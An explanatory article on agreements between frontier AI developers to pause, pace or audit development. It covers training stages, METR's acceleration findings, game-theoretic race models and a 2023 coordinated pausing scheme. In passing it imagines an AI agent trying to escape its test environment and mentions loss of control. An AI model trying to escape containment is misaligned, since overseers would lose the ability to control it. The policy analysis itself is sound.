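# Agreements between AI developers on shared oversight, pausing and audit access

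## What an agreement between AI developers has to settle

An agreement between AI developers is a set of commitments that two or more companies make to each other, whether or not anyone can enforce them. The most important parties are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mistral AI in France and several companies in China also train advanced models. These companies might agree to halt training under stated conditions, keep systems below a certain capability, or open their work to outside auditors.

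The idea drew wide attention on September 12, 2026, when, within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Any of them could in theory have slowed down alone at any time, but competition with each other and with China had driven much of the progress. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), this is why the industry's proposals depend on joint action and, to an extent, on government regulation.

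Slowing down can mean pausing or pacing. A pause stops a named activity, such as training or release, until a stated condition holds. Pacing slows gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, while development continues. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has nonetheless paused particular activities, which is consistent with his position only because each pause named what it stopped. Naming the activity to stop requires knowing how a model is developed.

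### The stages at which a limit can apply

In pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that this stage is the most expensive and time-consuming, and that it gives the model its basic abilities. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or solving a problem by long reasoning. A scoring procedure rates each attempt, and further training makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. Internal use begins when the company's staff start using the model, often well before anyone outside can. Release gives customers access, either through the developer's servers or because the developer publishes the weights, which nobody can recall once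 they are public. The stages overlap, because a company may continue reinforcement learning on a model that its engineers already use every day.

Anthropic applied limits at three of these stages in late 2026. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

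A pause on releases is the easiest kind of pause for outsiders to see, but it probably slows development the least. The developer still has the model's weights on its own machines, and its engineers can use the model to write training code, run experiments, or produce and grade data for its successor. The pause may even free computing capacity that would otherwise have served customers. Each successor is then a better tool for building the next one. This loop is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. The loop is full when no human takes part, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for that case, which the company says it has not reached.

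The best evidence on how much internal use matters comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August 12 and October 29, 2026. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the increase as 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR cautions that the 80% figure is very uncertain, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may overstate the real gain, and that Anthropic's researchers use the models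 mostly as assistants rather than as replacements.

Anthropic's technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence of the size of any effect. The commentator Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws the stronger conclusion that the speed-up is visible only when the internal models are included. Whether or not he is right, an observer who sees only released models is looking at an earlier state of the company.

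A rule meant to slow development therefore has to cover training or internal use. Anthropic has made a small start on internal use, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help with research into the capabilities of later ones.

### Seven questions and an invented clause

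Promises about AI safety often sound firmer than they are. Seven questions bring out what the parties have taken on:

1. Whom does the agreement bind?
2. What triggers a duty?
3. What does it limit?
4. Who checks?
5. What may the checker see?
6. What does a breach cost?
7. How does the agreement end?

A hypothetical agreement between developers might include this clause: "No member trains a model above level X until an auditor confirms safeguard Y." Y might be a monitoring system that catches an AI agent trying to leave its test environment. Most of the clause is still undecided, although it reads like a strict rule.

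An agreement would bind only the developers that sign it. Other developers could train what they like, and a member could finance a partner's model and then license it, so the drafters would have to cover subsidiaries and partners too. Non-signers are already a practical problem. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration of November 9, 2026, a pledge on AI safety by governments and companies, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

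"Above level X" is a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which extra safeguards or a pause are required. It is the hardest part of the clause to write because nobody knows for certain how capable a model will be before training it. The members must either forecast the level from the size of the planned training run or test the model at intervals and stop when it reaches the threshold. A forecast can be wrong, and testing at intervals means that the developer has more or less built the forbidden model by the time the duty begins.

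The members also need a shared measure of capability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that bear on AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across most intellectual work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Reinforcement learning produces much of that gain. If the threshold X were a perplexity score, a member could pretrain a model to just short of X and then make it considerably more capable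 without triggering the clause.

The verb "trains" leaves a similar gap. It may or may not cover reinforcement learning on an existing model, and it clearly excludes internal use. While waiting for its auditor, a member could use its current model to design the next one, then move very fast once the confirmation came. Smaller experiments would also continue, as they did during Anthropic's own delay. Amodei acknowledges, in notes that UA.News summarises, that those experiments will make up part of the lost time.

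An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard, so an auditor can't confirm Y until someone writes a standard for it. The clause also gives the auditor no role in judging X. Each member decides for itself whether its next model falls below the line, and a member that judges its own model too generously is never audited. The agreement also has to settle who picks the auditor. A developer can hire its own, which is cheap and quick but leaves the auditor dependent on the client. Alternatively, a common body could assign one. Amodei, writing about legislation, would have government agencies or licensed independent organisations do the testing.

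Whether one developer can verify that another is keeping an agreement depends on what the auditor may see and what it may tell the other parties. At Anthropic, METR's researchers saw training data, computing figures and results for unreleased models, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether its findings relied on the redacted material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

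That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it means rivals have to take METR's judgement on trust. Trust might be enough for the invented clause if the other members accept the auditor and the auditor saw everything it asked for, since they need only a yes or no on Y. A single visit would still miss anything the developer changed afterwards. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, nearly employee-level access inside the company, is more likely to notice such changes.

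The clause doesn't specify a penalty for a breach. A member that secretly trained past X might gain two months. Amodei, in a passage that Lotz quotes, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so two months could easily be worth more than any fine the members would agree to in advance. A fine also leaves the model in existence. To take away the gain, the agreement would have to specify what happens to the model. For example, it could require the member to lock the weights away, or to keep its staff from using them for a period equal to the lead it gained.

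Finally, the agreement has to settle how its terms can change and how members can leave. An auditor's confirmation that safeguard Y is in place ends the pause for one model, but the agreement still applies to later ones. If Y turns out to be impossible to build, the pause never ends. A developer outside the agreement may also pass capability threshold X, and members would then lose ground by continuing to pause. A regular review could move X as safeguards improve. Members also need to give reasonable notice before leaving, because a member that can leave on a day's notice is never committed for more than a day.

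With these points settled, the invented clause might read as follows. Members and the companies they control may not pretrain, further train or use for AI development any model above X until an auditor confirms Y. A model counts as above X if the group's common tests place it there, or if the size of the planned run predicts that they will. The group appoints the auditor, who has full access to the training records. A member in breach must seal the model and stop training for twice the time it gained. A member may leave on six months' notice. Each addition closes a gap but gives competitors another point on which they could fail to agree.

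### Five legal forms

The same words can have very different force in a company's own rulebook and in an act of parliament. An agreement is binding when whoever breaks it faces a consequence they cannot waive.

| Form | Who sets the terms | Who can change or drop them | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | One company | That company | Mainly criticism |
| Joint pledge | The signers | Each signer can walk away | Mainly criticism |
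| Contract | The parties | The parties together | Another party can sue for damages or a court order |
| Membership of a rule-making body | The body, under procedures its members accept | The body, sometimes over a member's objection | Fines, suspension or expulsion, if the rules provide for them |
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature | Penalties or orders from a regulator or court |

The comparison includes company policies because rivals can copy them, and statutes because they can apply to developers that would never sign an agreement. Neither is strictly an agreement, since a policy has only one party and a statute doesn't need anyone's consent.

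Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is a joint pledge that lists nine companies as signers. The developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", which goes well beyond a promise about release. But the declaration sets no capability level that would require a shutdown, no penalty for a breach and no end date, and it commits developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French group CeSIA says that the pledge lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), and the absence of a penalty supports that criticism.

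A contract would give each party a claim against the others, but the parties could also agree to excuse one another's breaches, and the public would usually have no say. Joining a rule-making body goes further in one respect, because a company accepts rules that have not yet been written. A body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its own members is called a self-regulatory organization. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring one, modeled on the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Whether membership binds a company depends largely on how easily it can leave. If it can resign before a fine is due, paying the fine is effectively voluntary. A company cannot opt out of a statute without leaving the jurisdiction, but a statute generally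 has little force outside that jurisdiction. In the United States, the states have led on AI regulation so far, while federal policymakers argue over whether federal law should override state law.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer has announced a binding agreement with another on pausing, capability limits or audit access. The Paris Declaration and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the White House's term for AI in general) are both pledges. Six companies signed the accord in September, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. At a meeting on December 3, the signers agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The three companies are still planning their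 standards body, without government oversight. Unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* say the founders are aiming for a launch in December or early 2027. On November 30, Amodei proposed principles for a law and OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on capability, but neither statement bound any other company. OpenAI said in its statement that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

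## Why developers race and what an agreement could change

A company that would prefer to slow down may still hurry if it expects its rivals to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down together was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In July 2026, more than 1,200 staff at the companies signed an open letter describing the same problem, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow the acceleration of AI unilaterally.

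Economists and philosophers have modeled the pressure on developers to race. Researchers can use these models to identify which conditions make a race more dangerous, and an agreement could change some of those conditions. The models can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, because the modelers assume the danger from the start.

### How much safety a racing team gives up

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the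 losers took.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability counts compared with corner-cutting. When μ is small, the teams are close together, and any of them can take the lead by being a little more reckless.

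Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n from the added danger in cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

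If each team knows only its own capability x, the weaker teams cut safety more. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's. Once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, the runner-up would rather lose than take that risk, so the leader has no reason to go lower.

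| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, small μ | Chance of disaster, large μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) | 0 |
| Its own, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

"Large" means at or above en in the first row, en − e + 1 in the second and e in the third. Putting some values into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

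| Case | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take large risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower it by building trust, sharing technology or merging, and that with enough coordination they could leave the equilibrium.

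In the model, the race is safest when nobody knows how anyone is doing, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for audits, though an auditor who gives rivals only a yes or no on safeguards would avoid some of the problem. The model also has only one round, so teams can't respond to each other's restraint with restraint of their own. Allowing that response would be the main benefit of knowing about a rival in an agreement.

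Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of firms with a different approach. In their model, firms race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks), and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

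This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also gives companies a selfish reason to want common rules, besides the protection from newcomers that critics suspect they want. In the model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too. The difficult part is making the commitment credible, and an agreement with outside checks is one way to do that.

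### A game for two companies

What an agreement has to do depends on what a company gains by breaking it. Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race. The payoffs below are invented, and each entry is what the company choosing the row receives.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets 1 more by racing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

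An agreement can change the result by penalizing companies that race. If an auditor catches a racing company with probability p and the penalty is F, racing against a company that pauses is worth 4 − pF on average. Pausing is worth 3, so it is the better choice when pF exceeds 1. The penalty must be more than 2 if the chance of detection is one in two, and more than 10 if it is one in ten. A penalty of 10 is two and a half times what a company could gain by racing alone. When inspection is weak, the necessary penalty soon exceeds what any company would agree to in advance, and perhaps what it could pay.

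The prospect of future dealings can also help sustain a pause. Suppose the companies play the game every quarter, and each pauses until the other races and then races for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff next quarter relative to the same payoff now. Keeping the pause is worth 3 every quarter, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings 4 once and 1 in each later quarter, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. The pause holds if the first total is at least as large as the second, which is true when δ is at least 1/3.

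An ordinary business easily meets that condition, since money next quarter is worth nearly as much as money today. But δ also depends on the chance that there will be another round worth playing. A company that thinks a lead of a few months could settle the race will put little weight on what comes after. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, similarly argues that very rapid progress would bring the situation closer to a game that the companies play only once, and so weaken their reasons to cooperate.

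Now suppose that a company racing alone also shares the risk of disaster, which cuts its payoff from 4 to 2.5. A company that is certain its rival will pause then does better to pause too, getting 3 instead of 2.5. If it is certain its rival will race, it still does better to race, getting 1 instead of 0. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both companies pause and one in which both race. This is called an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

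Suppose a company's payoff is 3 if it and its rival both pause, 2.5 if it races while the rival pauses, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses while the rival races. If the company thinks its rival will pause with probability q, it expects 3q from pausing and 2.5q + (1 − q) from racing, so pausing is better when q is above 2/3. At q = 1/2, it expects 1.5 from pausing and 1.75 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both paused and would gain nothing by racing if its rival paused.

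In the prisoner's dilemma, even perfect proof that its rival has paused isn't enough to make a company pause. Its payoff is still 1 higher if it races, so the agreement has to remove that gain. In the assurance game, proof is nearly all the company needs. It will pause if it is more than two thirds confident that its rival will too, so an auditor who raises its confidence from a half to three quarters changes its decision without a fine. Penalties still help a little, because an expected penalty of 0.25 for racing lowers the required confidence to one half.

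Askell and colleagues state the general condition algebraically and draw five factors from it. Cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other more, gain more from joint restraint, and lose less by showing restraint alone. It is also more likely when companies gain less from exploiting a restrained rival, and when a race is worse for everyone. An agreement can affect each factor. For example, if a pause covers only training and lets a company keep selling its existing models, the company's payoff from pausing alone might rise from 0 to 0.5. In the assurance game, that change alone lowers the required confidence to one half.

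The same authors argue that drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race each other to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for much of the harm that an unsafe product does. They also doubt that being first is always worth much in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. If being first isn't worth much, the payoff of 4 is too high.

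### Which game the developers are in

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a test for whether a company or country does better to stop building superintelligence if its rival has stopped. Let W be the value of winning the race and D the harm from a disaster, and count a world where nobody builds superintelligence as 0. A developer that builds alone, with a chance P of disaster, expects (1 − P)W − PD, so it does better to stop if P is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because nobody loses to a rival that has stopped.

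The test depends on what each decision-maker believes, and their beliefs differ. If one company thinks the risk is 20% and another thinks it is 1%, the first may be in an assurance game while the second is in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance achieves nothing. Askell and colleagues point out that the cautious company must also allow for a rival that sees little danger in cheating. An agreement among companies that disagree about the risk probably needs penalties, even if most members would comply without them.

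Statements like those of Hassabis and Amodei are weak evidence that a company would pause alongside its rivals, because a company that would exploit their pause has just as much reason to make them. Rivals' behavior when one developer actually stops is much stronger evidence.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time. Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk never falls as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

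A racing firm gains capability faster than a pacing one by 1 − g. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth when both race, and (1 − g)α to a single firm's when it takes its rival's speed as given. The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster, suitably averaged over the course of a race, compares with these two numbers. If the rate is below both, the firms race. If it is above both, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't. If it is between them, either can happen.

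With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, which lies between them, both firms would earn more by pacing together. But in an example where one firm starts slightly ahead and its rival never slows, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing on. This middle range is the assurance game again. Below the lower cutoff, neither firm would want an agreement, because both make more money racing even after counting the risk to themselves. If the public still wanted them to slow down, it would need a law. The model leaves out any concern the firms have for other people's losses. Such concern would make pacing easier.

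Faster safety research also makes pacing stable under a wider range of conditions. This is a reason for companies to share safety research, which they could agree to do even if they can't agree on a limit.

### Developers outside the agreement, and China

So far the game has had two players, both able to sign an agreement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same simplification but acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. Suppose a third developer refuses to join and gains ground while the others pause. In the assurance game, if this lowers the value of a joint pause from 3 to 2.75 and changes nothing else, each member must be 80% sure that the other will pause, up from 67%. If the value falls to 2.5, even certainty isn't enough. An agreement can hold with some developers outside it, but only barely if they are close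 behind.

For American companies, the most important developers outside an agreement are Chinese. People who cite China as a reason not to pause argue that Chinese developers won't stop, that they will catch up during a pause, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risk of carrying on.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after public figures called for a ban on developing it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Both can be true, since a company's roadmap isn't state policy, but Alibaba's plans matter more for an agreement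 between developers. The LessWrong essay notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but its author is unsure what to make of that.

The second step depends as much on the length of the pause as on the size of the American lead, which outsiders can't tell from released models alone. If the lead were eight months and Chinese developers kept up their present speed, a six-week pause would use up less than a fifth of it, while a one-year pause would use up all of it. Chinese developers might also slow down if they rely on American research to guide their own. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. This is plausible for short delays but doubtful for long ones unless China takes part.

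*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) puts numbers on the third step. In its example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading either to loss of control or to decisive Chinese military superiority, which the United States considers equally bad. Holding back is therefore riskier than building, but if an agreement can bring the chance of China going ahead below 10%, building becomes the riskier choice.

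Roussel and colleagues explore when that is possible, with countries as the players. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner takes, how much harm a catastrophe would do and how uncertain the technology is. Four situations result. In the first, both countries pause because the danger is so great. In the second, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In the third, each will pause if it trusts the other to. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the country behind races to overtake it.

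That fourth case matches the argument from China. In this model, a catastrophe would harm both countries equally, and they differ only in their position in the race. The country behind sees a small chance to overtake a leader that has stopped, and takes it unless the harm from a catastrophe would be great enough to deter it too. The paper argues that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters and opinion polls. Most of this evidence is Western, so it provides little information about the country that would be trying to overtake. The paper has not yet gone through peer review, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

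### Racing in secret

A company can also sign and then cheat. In the repeated game above, the other company noticed after one quarter. If it takes k quarters to notice, the cheating company gets a payoff of 4 in each of them, and the condition for keeping the pause becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. The discount factor δ must then be at least 0.58 for a delay of two quarters and 0.76 for a delay of four.

In their September paper, Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern when firms can see only each other's released models. A firm that breaks the agreement builds up a lead for as long as its internal work stays hidden, and keeps that lead after its rival finds out. In the middle range of risk, pacing can survive only if the work can't stay hidden for too long, because a longer delay makes breaking the agreement too tempting. They conclude that firms would benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress,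 for example by admitting embedded evaluators. This is the opposite of the 2013 result, because here a firm that sees its rival racing can respond.

In their earlier paper, each firm can stop only once and permanently, and neither is sure that the other is rational enough to stop at all. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes, but two rational firms almost never do so when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Agreeing to stop on the same date, with an auditor in each company confirming that both have stopped, would remove much of the advantage of waiting.

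Askell and colleagues note that where an agreement is ambiguous, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. A company that moves its engineers from a forbidden training run to an exempt one may be within the rules, but its rivals may still treat the move as a breach and start racing.

### The jump after a pause

During a pause on training, developers still receive new chips, and researchers still come up with ideas and test them in small experiments. When the pause ends, a developer can use all the new chips and ideas at once. Suppose the computing power available for a single training run doubles every six months. After a year's pause, the first new model would use four times as much as the last one. Developers would have skipped the model in between, which might have revealed a problem while it was still small.

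The objection is strong against a pause that simply ends on a set date. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't be used to answer it, because no firm in the model can exceed the maximum speed, even after a long pause. A staged restart would address most of the objection. The agreement could allow each new run no more than twice the computing power of the last, with tests in between. In the example, the developer would reach the same point in two steps instead of one, but with a longer delay. Limits on computing power don't limit gains from better algorithms, so the tests would also have to measure what the model can do.

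Even a pause that ends in a complete catch-up gives safety researchers extra time, though they may not be able to use it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world and researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. On that view, a pause is worth most when researchers have full access to the latest models, and a ban on internal use would defeat its purpose if it also shut out safety researchers.

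If existing models are already beyond what safety research can handle, they also remain dangerous during a pause in training.

### Losing a careful leader, and the cost of delay

If the most careful developer is in front, slowing it down may let a less careful one win. The 2013 model supports this worry when all developers know where the others stand. In that case, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity between developers (Δ/e). At full enmity (e = 1), a company that pauses alone and lets its lead shrink from 0.6 to 0.2 doubles the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%.

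A joint pause would, in theory, preserve the leading developer's advantage, but a developer in second place has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it there. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, the firms reach a stable pace only after the leader has waited for its rival to catch up. Amodei wants pacing without the loss of commercial advantage, which may be the hardest term for the leading company to get. The members would have to decide whether the agreement freezes their positions or lets the followers catch up first.

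The careful leader is also hard to identify. Anthropic's founding idea was that it could build AI carefully, succeed commercially and push others to compete on safety. Amodei now says that less severe incidents similar to OpenAI's attack on the company Hugging Face have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Every developer can convince itself that the world is safer with it in front, and if they all act on that belief, they will race each other.

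Delay has drawbacks even if everyone keeps the agreement. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still favours slowing down because he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

Suppose advanced AI would bring the same benefit every year for fifty years, and a disaster would wipe out all of it. A one-year delay would lose a fiftieth of the total, so by this rough calculation it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about two percentage points. Counting the lives a disaster would take strengthens the case for delay. But this calculation assumes that a cure next year and a cure in 2070 are equally valuable, which someone who is ill now has no reason to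 accept.

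## The 2023 coordinated pausing scheme

In early 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop its largest training runs for six months, and none did. Later that year, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a pause that would begin only when a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, and would last until the developer understood the problem and had adequate safeguards. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) still calls this the most developed pause proposal.

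### What stops, and for whom

The first of the scheme's five steps is to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, helping to develop biological weapons or manipulating people. A model fails if it performs the dangerous task well enough, though Alaga and Schuett don't specify how well. They want a high threshold because a pause is intrusive, but they don't want to miss a model that could cause severe harm.

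In the second step, the developer of the failed model pauses four activities:

- It stops training the model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and stops developing similar models.
- It does not release the failed model or similar ones.
- It restricts access to similar models that customers already use.
- It stops publishing related research, and perhaps stops doing that research, though Alaga and Schuett are less sure about this.

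The third step extends the pause to other developers. Once they hear of the failure, they stop developing and releasing similar models, restrict access to those already on the market and hold back related publications. Members would therefore have to agree in advance not to publish the weights of frontier models.

In the fourth step, the developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. The fifth step is to resume work once the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this threshold might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

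The scheme has two large gaps. Models can be similar in architecture, size, training data or computing power, and Alaga and Schuett leave the question of which should count to later research. The four activities also don't include internal use. Isolating the failed model would limit its use inside the company, but other developers could keep using similar models in their own research.

### Four versions and one failed test

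Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to put the scheme into practice.

| Version | Who declares a failed test | Who learns of it | What follows a refusal to pause | Who ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer or a tester it chooses | The public, if the developer publishes the result | Public criticism | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside tester that the contract requires | The other parties, from the developer | A contractual penalty | The parties together |
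| Shared auditor | The auditor | The other developers, from the auditor | A claim for breach of contract | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor that the law requires | A regulator, which alerts other developers | A fine | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Suppose there are three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar. Ash is training a model that breaks into a simulated company network during a test. Birch is training a model of about the same size, and Cedar already sells one.

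Under voluntary pausing, Ash's own staff may run the test and decide whether the result counts as a failure. The public expects Ash to publish its results before releasing the model, but if release is months away, Birch and Cedar may hear nothing until then unless an employee speaks up. Once the result is public, outside researchers can press all three to stop. Birch can reply that its model is different, and Cedar can reply that no customer has misused its product, though they lose some goodwill if they carry on.

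Under a pausing agreement, Ash must hire an outside tester and notify Birch and Cedar of the failure. Birch must halt its training run. Cedar must restrict a product that has never failed a test, so it has the strongest reason to refuse. If a pause would cost Cedar $2 billion and the penalty is $500 million, Cedar saves $1.5 billion by paying the penalty instead of pausing. Courts in many countries are reluctant to force a company to perform a contract when it can pay damages instead. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest large penalties tied to revenue. If Cedar earned $30 billion a year, a penalty of 10% of revenue would be $3 billion, which is more than the cost of pausing.

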